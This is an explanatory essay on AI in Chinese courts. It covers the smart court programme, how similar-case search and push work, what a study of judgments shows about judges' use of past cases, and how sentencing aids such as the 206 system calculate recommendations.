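# AI in Chinese Courts and What Its Record Shows About Oversight

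## Chinese courts and the smart court programme

"Smart court" is the official name of a Chinese programme, begun in 2016, to digitise and partly automate the work of courts. The Supreme People's Court (SPC) leads it. The SPC is China's highest court, but it hears only a small share of the country's cases, and much of its influence comes from the binding rules and policies it issues for the roughly 3,500 basic, intermediate and high courts below it. Those courts use software that finds past judgments similar to the case at hand, proposes sentences in criminal cases, warns when a draft judgment departs from the usual outcome, reports sensitive cases to senior officials and, most recently, drafts the reasoning of judgments. Judges still formally decide cases. How much control they have in practice depends partly on the software and partly on the court system, which had its own ways of steering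 judges long before it adopted the software.

### How a Chinese court decides a case

A single judge can hear simple civil disputes and minor criminal charges. For more serious cases, the court forms a collegiate panel of three, five or seven judges for that one case. Each judge belongs to a division, the court's department for a field such as criminal or commercial law. The adjudication committee is the court's highest body, made up of court leaders who review the files of the hardest cases. Court leaders are the president of the court, the division chiefs and their deputies. They manage the other judges and are politically responsible for the court's work.

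*Smart Courts, Smart Justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the programme, describes how a case moves up this hierarchy. A junior judge decides routine matters alone and takes a complicated one to the presiding judge. If it looks serious, the presiding judge brings it to a division meeting, where the division chief and the more experienced judges give their views on the outcome. Their discussion strongly influences whether the case goes on to the adjudication committee. When senior staff expect public controversy, political considerations may outweigh legal ones. A court can also get guidance from the court above it before ruling.

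Courts belong to what Chinese officials call the political-legal system, together with the police, the procuratorate (the prosecution service, which also recommends sentences) and the Communist Party's political-legal committees. These bodies exist mainly to work together, and much less to check one another. In March 2026 Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court (SPC), delivered the court's annual work report to the national legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), which pledged to uphold the Party's "absolute leadership".

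Papagianneas describes the courts as having a dual role. They settle disputes by law and carry out Party policy, and policy prevails when the two conflict. The legal scholar Donald Clarke disagrees, arguing that China has no meaningfully separate legal order because the same people and institutions exercise both legal and political power, and the law gives nobody a real means of resisting the Party. Papagianneas replies that citizens do get results through the law and that judges do try to widen its reach, though only for as long as the Party allows it. The disagreement matters for software because a tool that makes judgments more uniform could protect the law from local pressure, strengthen central control over judges, or quite possibly do both.

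Until the mid-2010s, court leaders could control outcomes more directly. Under the case-approval system, the judge who heard a case drafted the judgment, and a leader who had not heard it reviewed and approved the draft. Leaders could therefore distort the result, sometimes for money, and judges could avoid blame because nobody could say for certain who had decided the case.

In 2014 the Party's Central Committee made the rule of law the theme of a major reform, and in 2015 the SPC turned its provisions on courts into rules. Court leaders could no longer review and sign judgments in cases they had not heard, and any leader who intervened in a case had to leave a record. The adjudication committee lost some of its role, and a new "professional judges' meeting" could give panels non-binding advice. Judges became responsible for life for the quality of the cases they decided.

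According to the fieldwork that Papagianneas reviews, this formal abolition changed quite a lot. Judges became harder to pressure because they now bore the blame, and leaders became more hesitant to put an intervention on record because they could not know how it would be judged in a later political climate. But leaders kept a duty to supervise sensitive cases, and much of the later software exists to help them do so.

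### Why courts turned to software

The reforms that gave judges more freedom also set a quota on judgeships, which cut the number of court staff with the power to decide cases and left each remaining judge with more to do. Demand has kept growing since. Courts took in 37.486 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before, according to the Supreme People's Court. In the southern city of Shenzhen, 1,173 judges handle over 700,000 cases a year, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). That is about 600 cases per judge, or more than two every working day.

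The quality of judgments was a separate concern. Chinese courts had convicted innocent people based on confessions, sometimes under pressure to meet targets in anti-crime campaigns, and defendants in similar cases received noticeably different sentences. The SPC responded with the slogan "similar judgments for similar cases". China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019) explains that the SPC promoted this consistency to supervise trials effectively as well as to treat the parties fairly. A court that knows the normal outcome for a type of case can also identify judges who depart from it.

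That also helps against corruption. Courts used to depend on local governments for money, and local political and business interests easily captured some of them. A judge who has taken a bribe will find it harder to hide an odd result in a system that logs each step and compares each outcome. In 2016 Zhou Qiang, then the SPC's president, told courts to use information systems to "leave traces throughout the trial and enforcement process".

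Researchers disagree about how central this element of control is. Papagianneas thinks the programme's designers wanted tighter supervision of judges, and that several earlier studies were wrong to treat it as a regrettable side effect of a drive for efficiency. Official texts mostly support his view. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on the use of AI in the courts (*关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*) list lighter routine work for judges, clean justice and better judicial management side by side as goals.

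The Shanghai High People's Court told bidders for the second phase of its "digital court" that it had begun in 2023 with the supervision of trials, building small tools that flag defects in cases. It now wanted to extend the system to help judges handle cases, according to the tender specification, *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*. Shanghai is only one city, and its earlier 206 system, an AI system for criminal cases dating from 2017, already gave judges some assistance. Still, the court's decision to build monitoring tools before extending the system to help judges strongly suggests that the monitoring was deliberate.

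### From scanned files to a national platform

The SPC began laying the groundwork for smart courts in 2013, before the programme had that name. It issued a five-year plan for information technology in the courts and began to open three public websites. One streams hearings, one lets litigants follow their case, and one, China Judgments Online, publishes court decisions. Papagianneas reports that China Judgments Online held over 137 million decisions by November 2022. The official purpose of the sites was transparency, but they also gave developers an enormous collection of text from which software could learn what courts usually do.

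Zhou introduced the term "smart court" in the SPC's 2016 work report. That year the SPC also issued guidance on electronic case files, telling courts to digitise papers as they came in instead of archiving them at the end. Nearly everything that followed depends on this digitisation, because a program cannot compare a case with others until it can read the file.

Two provinces had meanwhile tried very different kinds of electronic court. Jilin, in the north-east, moved its existing procedure online for every kind of case and changed little else. Zhejiang, on the east coast, worked with the e-commerce company Alibaba to build a system that handled only disputes over purchases on Alibaba's shopping sites, entirely online from filing to judgment. Papagianneas sees the Zhejiang version as the model for many later projects.

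In 2017 the SPC followed with its Opinion on Accelerating Smart Court Construction, which called for courts to handle all their business online, open the whole process to the public as far as the law allows, and offer intelligent services throughout. That year the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, so courts that wanted to experiment now had political backing from both the SPC and the State Council.

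The Supreme People's Court (SPC) sets principles, local courts experiment in their own ways, and the SPC later tries to turn the results into common standards. This tends to be slow and expensive because by then each place has its own technology. As a result, there is no standard smart court. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in criminal justice, found that courts still differed in their equipment as of September 2025. A finding about one province's software therefore may not hold in another.

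Since 2022, China's court AI has become more centralised. In its AI opinions that year, the Supreme People's Court set targets of a fairly complete system of judicial AI by 2025 and one that supports the entire judicial process at a high level by 2030. It also said that AI must never replace the judge in deciding a case. In November 2024 it introduced its own large language model, a type of AI trained on large amounts of text that can read and write documents. The Party's Central Committee then called for stronger "digital courts" in February 2025. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026) describes a unified national platform, known as "one network", on which court authorities can supervise each case through its full process, with AI in an auxiliary role. This is a considerable change for supervision, which was once limited to local systems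 and can now extend across the country.

### How many courts have the tools

Nearly all Chinese courts appear to use AI. According to the 2023 Report on Informatization Development of Chinese Courts, cited in Sprick's *AI for China's Courts*, 98% of courts used generative AI, 91% used sentencing aids, and over 97% had similar-case push, which automatically shows a judge past judgments that the software rates as similar.

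These percentages count courts, regardless of how much their judges use the tools. The gap between availability and use can be wide, even for online filing, an older and simpler tool. *Informatization of Chinese Courts in 2019 and Outlook for 2020*, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, reported that 97.8% of courts offered online filing in 2019, while litigants filed 33.2% of first-instance civil, commercial and administrative cases that way. Sprick gives no comparable usage rate for case push or sentencing aids, so the 97% and the 91% are best read as upper limits on how far these tools have entered daily work.

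Similarly, Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* relayed a claim from the SPC in 2022 that AI had a role in every verdict. Software that transcribes courtroom speech would be enough to make that true.

The strangest figure is the 98% for generative AI, a term Sprick does not define. Today it suggests a language model that composes text, but the dates make that meaning very unlikely here. The Academy's Institute of Law issued one edition of the report in May 2023, evaluating courts in 2022, and another in May 2024 (Cao, 2024, *Courts use of technology makes legal services more accessible*). For most of 2022, almost no suitable models were available. Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings... Chinese Courts Claim "70% Accuracy"* reported that in late November 2023 the Intermediate Court in Suzhou had only just obtained permission to introduce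 generative AI for drafting judgments, after a pilot on loan, labour and housing lease disputes. A pilot in one city would not have made the news if 98% of courts had been doing the same.

By then, courts did have an older kind of document generation. *中国法院信息化发展报告(No.4·2020)(英文版)* (田, 陈 and colleagues, 2021), the English edition of the Academy's yearbook, describes systems that produce standard documents at the press of a key and help with judgments by reusing passages from indictments, pleadings and transcripts. Courts in Hebei province generated more than 24 million documents with such a system, of which 1.95 million, under a tenth, were judgments. The 98% figure most probably counts any court with software of this type. This is an inference from the dates and the earlier usage, but it fits far better than the alternative, and it means the figure cannot show how many courts had language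 models in 2023.

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the people who commissioned them. The research offices of local courts write up their own projects, and the Academy collects the accounts in its yearbook as "model cases" for other courts. These accounts are valuable because they often describe in detail what a program does, but they are a poor guide to failure, since a court has little reason to submit a project that its judges ignored.

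The Academy also publishes evaluations labelled "third-party", but they are less independent than the label suggests. According to the author notes in 陈 and 田's *Third-Party Evaluation Report on “Intelligent Litigation Service” of Chinese Courts (2018)*, Tian He (田禾), one of the two authors, sits on the SPC's own expert committee on information technology. The Academy's report on 2019 says twice that Chinese courts lead the world in the field, but it also criticises unsolved technical barriers and friction between online and offline procedure. China Daily's *Report issued on judicial digital advancement* (2023) relays a later call for courts to integrate their platforms better and pay more attention to the quality of cases. Such criticisms are more credible than the praise around them because the authors had every incentive to leave them out.

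Official speeches need a different sort of caution. Zhu (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*, explains that the court and then senior Party leaders review the SPC's annual report before the president delivers it. The report is excellent evidence of what the leadership wants, but weaker evidence of what happens in local courtrooms. State media mostly repeat such material.

CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster, reported that by November 2024 prosecutors had built over 6,000 data models for spotting legal errors and abuses, which had produced more than 600,000 leads and 140,000 formal cases. Fewer than one in four leads became a case. The totals do not show how many of the others were false alarms, and they come from the procuratorate, which benefits if its own work looks effective.

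Interviews can reveal what official accounts leave out, such as whether judges read the recommendations at all, but they have become very hard to get. Papagianneas had planned to study judges at work but lost access to China during the pandemic. In 2022 he sent a short questionnaire to a few judges through personal contacts. One replied but avoided the questions about fairness. He learned that others had declined after their superiors refused permission because of his university. Judges who do talk to researchers are therefore likely to have permission or a mutual contact, and may not be typical.

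Research based on published judgments does not depend on who is willing to talk to researchers. China Judgments Online holds almost 160 million judgments by Sprick's count, enough for statistical comparisons of sentences across courts and years. But the SPC has never required courts to publish everything, and since 2021 it has reduced what the public can see, with criminal and administrative cases among those cut most. Judgments record the sentence and the stated reasons, but seldom what the software proposed. To find an effect, researchers have to compare outcomes before and after a court installed a system, or between courts with and without one, and rule out whatever else changed in the meantime.

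## How software finds and shows similar cases

Chinese judges find similar past cases in two ways. Similar-case push displays them on the judge's screen automatically. Similar-case search requires the judge to look for them before deciding certain kinds of case, using either push software or an ordinary keyword search. A duty to look at past cases is much weaker than a duty to follow a program's recommendations.

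### From the case file to a ranked list

Automatic recommendations start with the electronic case file. *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the Supreme People's Court's information centre, describes software that recognises the text of scanned and uploaded documents and uses it to recommend legal provisions and similar cases. The program may compare whole texts or first reduce each case to tags such as the charge, the sum of money and the place.

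The program then needs a way to measure similarity. *A Survey on Law Case Retrieval Technology*, a Chinese review of the field, divides the methods into shallow and deep. Shallow methods mostly count shared words. Deep methods use a neural network to turn each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors even if their wording differs. A common way to compare vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program ranks past cases by score and shows the judge the highest-scoring ones inside the case-handling system, so the judge does not have to type a query.

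Two cases can get a high similarity score and still differ in law. Suppose a defendant enters a home through an unlocked door and takes a phone and cash worth 800 yuan in total. In an earlier case, someone took a phone and cash worth the same amount from a restaurant table, and the court found no crime because the local minimum for theft was 2,000 yuan. The new case should end differently, even though the charge and value are the same, because Article 264 of China's Criminal Law makes stealing from a home a crime whatever the value.

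A third case might involve a burglar who took jewellery worth 6,000 yuan from a home. A very simple program could compare five tags and divide the weight of the matching tags by the total weight.

| Tag in the new case | Restaurant theft | Jewellery theft |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of theft | match | match |
| Value under 1,000 yuan | match | no match |
| Phone taken | match | no match |
| Cash taken | match | no match |
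| Home entered | no match | match |
| Score if all tags weigh 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Score if "home entered" weighs 6 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

With equal weights, the judge sees the misleading case first. Giving more weight to entering a home fixes that, but it would be wrong in a dispute over a used phone's value, where the restaurant case might be more useful. The right weights depend on the legal question, so a formula with one fixed set can't suit every dispute.

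Researchers have tried to include the law in the measure of similarity. Li, Wang and Fan (2024), in *Fact-based similar case retrieval methods based on statutory knowledge*, criticise earlier work for ignoring legal logic. Their model uses the verbs in a case to map its events, adds the statutory provisions for each charge, and passes both to a neural network that scores how well cases match. They also built a test collection around charges that are easy to confuse. One of its sample entries is a theft through an unlocked door, much like the one above.

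The researchers measured ranking quality on a scale that reaches 100 when the most relevant cases come first, in the right order. For the first ten results, their full model scored 94.64. It scored 90.34 without the statutory provisions and 89.08 without the map of events. Legal knowledge helped, though the model was already quite good without it. This was a laboratory test on the researchers' own collection, and it does not show that the products in courts work this way.

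### What the 2020 guidance requires

The SPC issued national guidance on similar-case search on 27 July 2020, and it took effect four days later. Zhang (2020), in a summary for the Law Library of Congress, sets out its terms article by article. A judge must search in four situations:

1. the case is due to go to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee;
2. the rules for deciding it are unclear or courts do not yet apply them uniformly;
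3. a court president or division chief demands a search under their supervisory powers;
4. other circumstances call for one.

Judges need not search for similar cases when a case is routine and the law is settled because, according to China Justice Observer, they do not have time to search in every case. But the third and fourth situations can be read broadly, and the legal scholar Lu Xu argues in *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System* that they quickly made searching an integral part of judicial work. In November 2021 the SPC also expanded the search requirement for cases it hears itself.

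The guidance ranks the sources. Guiding cases, a numbered series that the SPC selects and edits, come first. There were 229 by May 2024. The SPC's other model cases and its own judgments come next, followed by the cases and judgments of the province's high court, and finally the judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court. A judge who finds a similar case at one level need not go on to the next. Except for guiding cases, judges should give priority to cases from the past three years.

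That preference for recent cases would look odd to a lawyer trained in a system of binding precedent. In a comment on Supreme People's Court Monitor, Donald Clarke takes it as a sign that Chinese courts use cases much as a bureaucracy would, to reduce errors, and that respect for precedent plays little part.

Guiding cases are the only similar cases that judges are obliged to use. The Chinese verb for this obligation is *canzhao*, which English writers have translated as anything from "refer to" to "comply with". Lu Xu prefers "consult and follow". The obligation ends if a guiding case conflicts with later law or is replaced by a newer guiding case. Judges may consider any other similar case but do not have to follow it.

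The court's duty to answer the parties also depends on the type of case cited. If a prosecutor, party or lawyer cites a guiding case, the court must state in the reasoning of its judgment whether it referred to the case, and why. If they cite any other case, the court may respond in other ways, such as an explanation at the hearing. Susan Finder, who runs Supreme People's Court Monitor, suspected when the guidance came out that judges would mostly answer orally, because written reasons expose them to more risk under the judicial responsibility system.

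When a search is required, judges must also record the platform, the method, the results and how they used them. This record goes into a part of the file that the parties and their lawyers cannot see, so the court's leaders can check the search far more easily than the parties can.

These rules leave the final decision on similarity to the judge, not the software. Wang and Sun (2020), in a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, cite Article 6, which has the judge in charge compare the results with the pending case and decide whether they are similar cases. The judge is also responsible for the accuracy of the search, though someone else often runs it. Yuan (2022), a law student who had interned at three levels of court, describes in *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts* often running the searches personally. The judge's assistant usually reviewed the results before the judge saw them.

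### A smaller collection of chosen cases

A search across tens of millions of judgments can turn up good decisions, bad ones and contradictory ones. In February 2024 the SPC launched a curated alternative, the People's Court Case Database. It holds guiding cases and a new type, "reference cases", which SPC staff have reviewed and edited. Lower courts, universities and members of the public can propose a case. A division of the SPC then discusses it, a senior SPC official approves it, and the SPC's Research Office checks its form and substance.

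The database held 4,338 cases about ten months after its launch, according to Finder's *Update on the People's Court Case Database*. That is roughly one for every 37,000 judgments on China Judgments Online. Finder asked a small, unscientific sample of experienced judges in big cities what they thought of it. All said they would consult it, because they had to and because it helped when the cases were similar. But several complained that it had too few cases in any one area of law to allow a proper comparison. One said the original judgments were hard to trace without names and case numbers, and that the summaries were too abstract and left out too many facts. In the theft example, a summary that left out where the phone was could mislead a judge.

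The SPC issued rules for the database on 7 May 2024, and they took effect the next day, according to Mok (2024) in *Supreme People's Court, Work Rules for the Development and Operation*. Sources differ on how far the rules' search duty goes. The SPC's Research Office (2024) wrote that courts "should" search the database when trying cases and refer to similar cases in it, without limiting this to the four situations of 2020. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (2024) describes a stronger duty to rule in line with similar cases. Finder reads the duty more narrowly, as applying only when a judge is already carrying out a similar-case search.

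The Research Office is in charge of the database, so its broader wording probably reflects what the SPC wants. Finder's version may be closer to what a busy judge does. Either way, a judge may draw on a reference case when reasoning but may not use it as the legal basis of a judgment. The rules also give judges an incentive to use database cases, because courts should count that use in judges' performance evaluations.

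### Must judges consult AI in every case?

In 2022 the news site EurAsian Times reported that China's smart court system required judges to consult AI on each case and to explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. If true, that would make the software's answer the default throughout the country. The site quoted the information centre's paper by Xu Jianfeng and colleagues as evidence of the system's reach.

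The paper by Xu and colleagues contains neither requirement. It lists the recommendation of similar cases as one form of "intelligent assistance", alongside error correction in documents and speech recognition in the courtroom. The claim is almost certainly wrong as a description of the national rules, because the 2020 guidance requires a search only in certain situations, allows keyword searches, and requires written reasons in the judgment only when someone cites a guiding case.

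The idea that Chinese judges have a national duty to obey AI may have grown out of real local rules. Wang and Sun note that in December 2019 Beijing's high court told judges to search for similar cases in all ordinary civil cases. In July 2020 Jiangsu province set up a compulsory system of search reports. Some courts also use software that flags draft judgments that depart from similar cases. Someone could easily infer a national duty from these practices combined, but the documents do not establish one.

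The same paper is also the source of another popular figure. Xu and colleagues wrote that the smart court "can reduce the clerical work of judges by more than 30%". Chen reported this as AI having cut the average judge's workload by more than a third. Thirty per cent is less than a third, and clerical work is only part of a judge's job. If it took up half of a judge's time, a 30% cut would save 15% of the total.

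Even the smaller claim is hard to assess. The paper does not explain how the saving was measured or what it was compared with, and the head of the centre responsible for the programme co-wrote the paper. The figure also covers the entire smart court, including electronic files and automatic transcripts, so it does not show how much time similar-case push alone saves.

### How judges used past cases in 10,000 judgments

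Lu Xu's study is the best public evidence on what judges do with past cases, because it rests on what they wrote in their judgments. Between November 2021 and January 2022, Xu searched China Judgments Online for judgments from 2019 to 2021 that mentioned guiding cases, and for judgments of any date that mentioned similar-case search. The national duty to search for similar cases began only in mid-2020. The two groups totaled 10,105 full texts.

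In many of the judgments in the first group, litigants had mistaken other kinds of published case for guiding cases. After removing these judgments and merging linked ones, such as a trial and its appeal, Xu had 806 cases involving guiding cases and 2,883 involving similar-case search.

Litigants cited guiding cases in 622 of the 806 cases. Courts responded in only 98 and followed the cited case in 24. They were silent 84% of the time, despite a clear instruction to respond. Xu gives the rate of silence as 65%, because that calculation also includes the 173 cases in which the judge brought up a guiding case without being asked. Judges evidently found guiding cases much more useful when they, rather than a litigant, had chosen them.

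In the similar-case group, judgments did not address the cases litigants raised or their requests for a search about 85% of the time. This is less damning, since the rules let courts respond outside the judgment. The figure fits Finder's prediction, but a judgment's silence does not show whether the judge answered orally or even ran a search.

Similarly, Xu found no appellate court that had expressly overturned a judgment for failing to follow a guiding case, which undercuts the common view among English-language scholars that guiding cases bind courts in practice. But appellate courts sometimes sent cases back because the lower court had not searched for similar cases, and in a couple of other cases because it had ignored a guiding case that a litigant cited. Appellate courts therefore appear to enforce the duty to consider past cases more strongly than the duty to follow them.

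When judges did use guiding cases, they mostly read them narrowly. In Guiding Case No. 24, the most cited, a car hit an elderly pedestrian whose osteoporosis made the injury worse, and the court held that the osteoporosis did not reduce the insurer's liability. Later courts distinguished osteoporosis, as a natural effect of age, from illnesses such as heart disease, and they rarely applied the case outside traffic accidents. Some courts dismissed a guiding case in a single sentence saying that the facts were different. As in the theft example, they were choosing which difference mattered, and they often gave hardly any reasons for their choice.

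The search duty also changed what judges use past cases for. In most legal systems, precedents help with questions of law, but Xu found Chinese judges who used similar-case search to establish facts. One judge looked up the typical daily compensation in the area for the loss of use of a lorry, to save the parties the cost of proving it. A court hearing a dispute over a married couple's debt relied on facts and the wife's statements from two earlier cases about a different debt.

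Courts also used case-search software, which they had adopted to make the law more uniform, to count a shopper's past compensation claims and decide whether the person was a genuine consumer or a professional hunter of counterfeit goods. One such litigant objected that this invaded her privacy, and the appellate court replied that the lower court was simply doing its job.

China Judgments Online is incomplete, and Xu estimates that the guiding-case sample captured a little over 40% of the relevant judgments. A keyword search also finds only what judges chose to mention. Other researchers compared the wording of judgments and found that judges rely on guiding cases silently many times more often than they cite them. Judgments also almost never identify the similar cases that a search turned up. Xu can therefore show that hundreds of judges openly discussed past decisions, in a system that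 had rules against citing them until about 2010. The study cannot show how often a search changed a result or whether push software had found the case.

### Why matches go wrong

Some of the faults come from the data. According to Xu, the share of judgments uploaded to China Judgments Online fell below 10% in some fields, such as administrative litigation, after the cuts to the site. Chinese judgments also tend to explain their reasoning poorly, and software cannot match cases on facts that the judgments omit.

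Other faults are technical. *A Survey on Law Case Retrieval Technology*, which compares three of the main platforms, found that most were still at an early stage and lacked stable algorithms that could explain their results. A judge may see that the restaurant theft ranks first but not that the program gave no special weight to the home. The survey recommends larger collections of hand-labelled cases, but the labels help only if the labellers agree on which facts matter.

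Zhu and Hong (2024), who studied similar-case search in the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai, warn that strict and cumbersome rules could turn searching into a formality. Zhu's affiliations include a district court in Shanghai, which gives the warning some weight. Zhu and Hong would limit compulsory searches to cases where the rules are missing or unclear, and they stress that the duty is only to start a search, not to adopt its results.

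Legal scholars want judges to do more of the comparing themselves. Sun Haibo (2024) argues that a judge can use a past case only after establishing that it is similar in substance, and warns against taking uniformity in judgments to extremes. Yang Zhiwen (2022) proposes that judges argue for the similarity step by step and answer objections about the differences. If the shared and differing features seem equally important, the judge should explain how they weighed them. Yang's method would work well for the two thefts, but many judges do not have time for it.

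The judge formally decides which cases count as similar, but other people have already made much of that decision. SPC staff choose what enters the Case Database, developers choose which features of a case affect its score, and an intern or assistant may choose which results to pass on. A careful judge can reject a bad match but will probably never learn of a better one that ranked too low to appear on the screen.

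## How sentencing aids produce a recommendation

A sentencing aid proposes a sentence or a range, whereas a program that shows similar cases leaves the judge to work out what they mean for the sentence. A sentencing aid can calculate its proposal from the official sentencing guidelines or predict a sentence from past judgments, and some products probably do both. Chinese scholars were writing about computer-assisted sentencing in the 1980s, and a district court in Zibo, Shandong province, introduced sentencing software in 2006, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice.

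### Arithmetic from the guidelines

The Supreme People's Court and the national procuratorate jointly issued the current sentencing guidelines. They took effect on 1 July 2021 and cover prison sentences for 23 common crimes, as 罗 (2021) reported for the state news agency Xinhua. China had already used earlier versions for years. In *Structuring Judicial Discretion in China*, Roberts and Pei describe the 2014 version as part of a wider movement, mostly in Western countries, to guide judges' discretion in sentencing.

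In *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, the criminal law scholar Wang Yijue (2025) breaks the sentencing calculation into three steps. The court first picks a starting point from the basic facts of the crime. It then adds time for further facts, such as a larger sum stolen, to reach the base sentence. Finally, it adjusts that sentence by percentages for circumstances such as a guilty plea, and considers the case as a whole before announcing the sentence.

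Suppose someone steals 8,000 yuan in a place where theft becomes a crime at 3,000. The court sets a starting point of eight months for the first 3,000 yuan and adds four months for the other 5,000, so the base sentence is 12 months. The thief has an earlier conviction, for which the court adds 10%. The thief has also pleaded guilty and returned the money, for which the court takes off 40%:

12 × (1 + 0.10 − 0.40) = 8.4 months

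The months and percentages here are illustrative, but the guidelines set a limit on the reduction. For a defendant who pleads guilty, accepts punishment and has also done something like returning the money, the court may take off up to 60%, or more if the crime is minor. At 60%, the thief would get 6 months. With no reduction, the sentence would be 13.2 months. A program can do this arithmetic, but the guidelines give only a range and leave the choice of percentage to the court. Under the guidelines, courts should also be sparing with leniency for gang crime, serious violence and drug offences, and generous when the crime is minor, but this guidance is easier for a judge to apply than for a programmer to put into code.

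The order of the steps matters too. The court adds and subtracts most percentages together, but it first applies a few, such as the reduction for a minor role in a joint crime, to the base sentence. If the thief was only an accomplice and the court takes off 25% for that, the base falls to 9 months and the final sentence to 6.3 months. A program that combined all the percentages in one sum would get 5.4 months.

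Wang also warns against counting the same good conduct twice. The reduction for pleading guilty can already include credit for returning the money. If the software took off another 15% for the repayment, the original 8.4 months would become 6.6.

Some of the guidelines' arithmetic is hard to defend. In the example, the first 3,000 yuan accounted for about 2.7 months of the thief's sentence per thousand, and the rest for only 0.8. Peng Yali's 2021 study of theft sentences, *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构*, proposes that courts consider the whole sum at once. Some Chinese scholars also complain that judges settle on a total by instinct and then fill in the steps to match. Wang doesn't think this makes the guidelines worthless, since the result still has to pass through the steps. But a tidy calculation in a court's file may not show how the judge arrived at the sentence.

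### Prediction from past judgments

The simplest kind of prediction is an average. In a drunk-driving case, the judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage, and the software displays the average sentence in matching past cases. This works as long as there are enough matches.

Often, few past cases share the same combination of sentencing factors. In *基于法官集体经验的量刑预测研究*, Bai Jianjun (2016) collected 147,229 judgments from China Judgments Online for the crime of causing a serious traffic accident. They contained more than 8,000 combinations of the factors that judges are legally required to consider, or about 18 cases per combination on average. Many combinations must have appeared in far fewer cases.

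Bai, a law professor at Peking University, used multiple linear regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor adds to the sentence when the others stay the same. A rare combination can then draw on cases that share only some of its factors. Bai's final formula gives the prison term in days:

115.8 + 329.7 × deaths + 165.2 × serious injuries + 591.3 if the driver fled + 28.8 if unlicensed − 63.9 if the driver surrendered + terms for ten other factors

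For a driver who was entirely at fault, killed one person and fled, the formula gives just under 1,037 days, or about 34 months. Actual sentences in cases with those facts averaged close to that, at 1,015 days, but ranged from 510 to 1,530 days. A judge who saw only the prediction would not know how much the sentences varied.

Bai also describes a sentence that may have been too harsh. An unlicensed driver who was entirely at fault seriously injured one person, fled, and was sentenced to 1,260 days. The predicted sentence was 837 days, but the published formula gives 901 for those facts. The 64-day difference matches the reduction for surrender, so the driver had probably surrendered and Bai's description left that out. Software that reads case files can also miss a surrender, which here would add about two months to the recommendation.

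### What "certainty" measures

Bai's best-known result is that the "certainty" of sentencing rose from 30.5% to 51.1%, and then to 73.4%. These figures are values of *R²*, the share of the variation in prison terms that the statutory factors explain together:

*R²* = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average sentence)

An *R²* of 1 means the formula reproduces every sentence exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. A certainty of 51.1% therefore describes how much better the formula does than guessing the average, not how many sentences it gets right. In the cases behind that figure, always guessing the average would have given a typical error of 332 days, and the formula reduced this to 232. That is a real improvement, but an error of more than seven months is large when the average sentence is about 17 months.

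The first increase comes from comparing two overlapping samples. The 30.5% figure covers all the judgments, from 2000 to 2015, and the 51.1% figure covers only the 92,390 from 2014 and 2015, after the 2014 guidelines took effect. Bai credits the guidelines for the increase. They may well have helped, but if sentencing levels changed between 2000 and 2015, one formula would fit the full sample badly even if judges had been consistent within each year. The older judgments on the SPC's website may also not be typical, because the SPC began to open the site only in 2013.

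For the second increase, Bai removed the roughly 10% of cases that the formula predicted worst and fitted it again. This would raise *R²* whatever the courts had done, so the increase isn't evidence about judges. Removing some of the cases was reasonable, because Bai's software had misread some judgments and others left out legitimate reasons for a lower sentence, such as compensation for the victim. But some might have been the arbitrary sentences that a study of certainty should count. Bai also did not test the formula on cases kept out of the sample, and no one can tell in advance which new cases will be outliers. The 73.4% is best read as a measure of how well the formula fits the roughly 90% of cases it already predicted best.

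Certainty is also different from fairness, as Bai acknowledges. If every court were too harsh in the same way, *R²* would be high. The formula also predicts only the length of a prison term, but the more important question for most of these drivers was whether they would go to prison at all. Courts suspended about 83% of the prison terms, ranging from 53% in Beijing to 97.4% in the north-western region of Ningxia. Bai analysed suspension separately, but an aid that displays only a number of months would leave suspension out.

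Any method that learns from past judgments also learns their faults. Peng found that in theft cases, mitigating circumstances affected prison terms less than aggravating ones. A program trained on those cases would tend to repeat the imbalance. Wang gives an example from England, where courts passed unusually severe sentences after the 2011 riots to deter others. A model trained on those sentences, without information about why they were severe, could recommend similar ones in calmer times. Wang therefore suggests that, at least for now, software should estimate only how much punishment the crime itself deserves, and judges should assess how dangerous the offender is.

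### The 206 system and Xiao Baogong

The Shanghai High People's Court built the 206 system with the AI company iFlytek. According to the Oxford Institute, more than 400 officials from the courts, the procuratorate and the police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards to put into the code. The system is now in its fourth version, and several other provinces have similar iFlytek products.

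Police, prosecutors and judges use the system at different stages. It checks whether the police have submitted each required piece of evidence. When the case reaches a prosecutor, the system can suggest whether to detain the suspect, show similar cases and predict the sentence, which helps the prosecutor decide what to recommend to the court. The judge can also consult it before sentencing.

*When Algorithms Meet Justice*, a summary by the legal scholars Wu and Lin of their research on the system, reports that it considers over 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. Bai's formula has only 15, and forgiveness is among the facts Bai could not reliably get from judgments. Employment history is more worrying because, as Wang points out, software can use employment or income as a stand-in for membership of a disadvantaged group, even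 if its developers never entered the group as a variable.

The training data for the 206 system include the statutory punishment, the base sentence and the sentence the court announced. This suggests that the system follows the steps in the guidelines and uses past cases to estimate how far judges usually moved at each one. If so, it could recommend a specific reduction between 10% and 60%, but it would base that figure on what judges usually did. The guidelines left the choice open so that judges could respond to the individual case.

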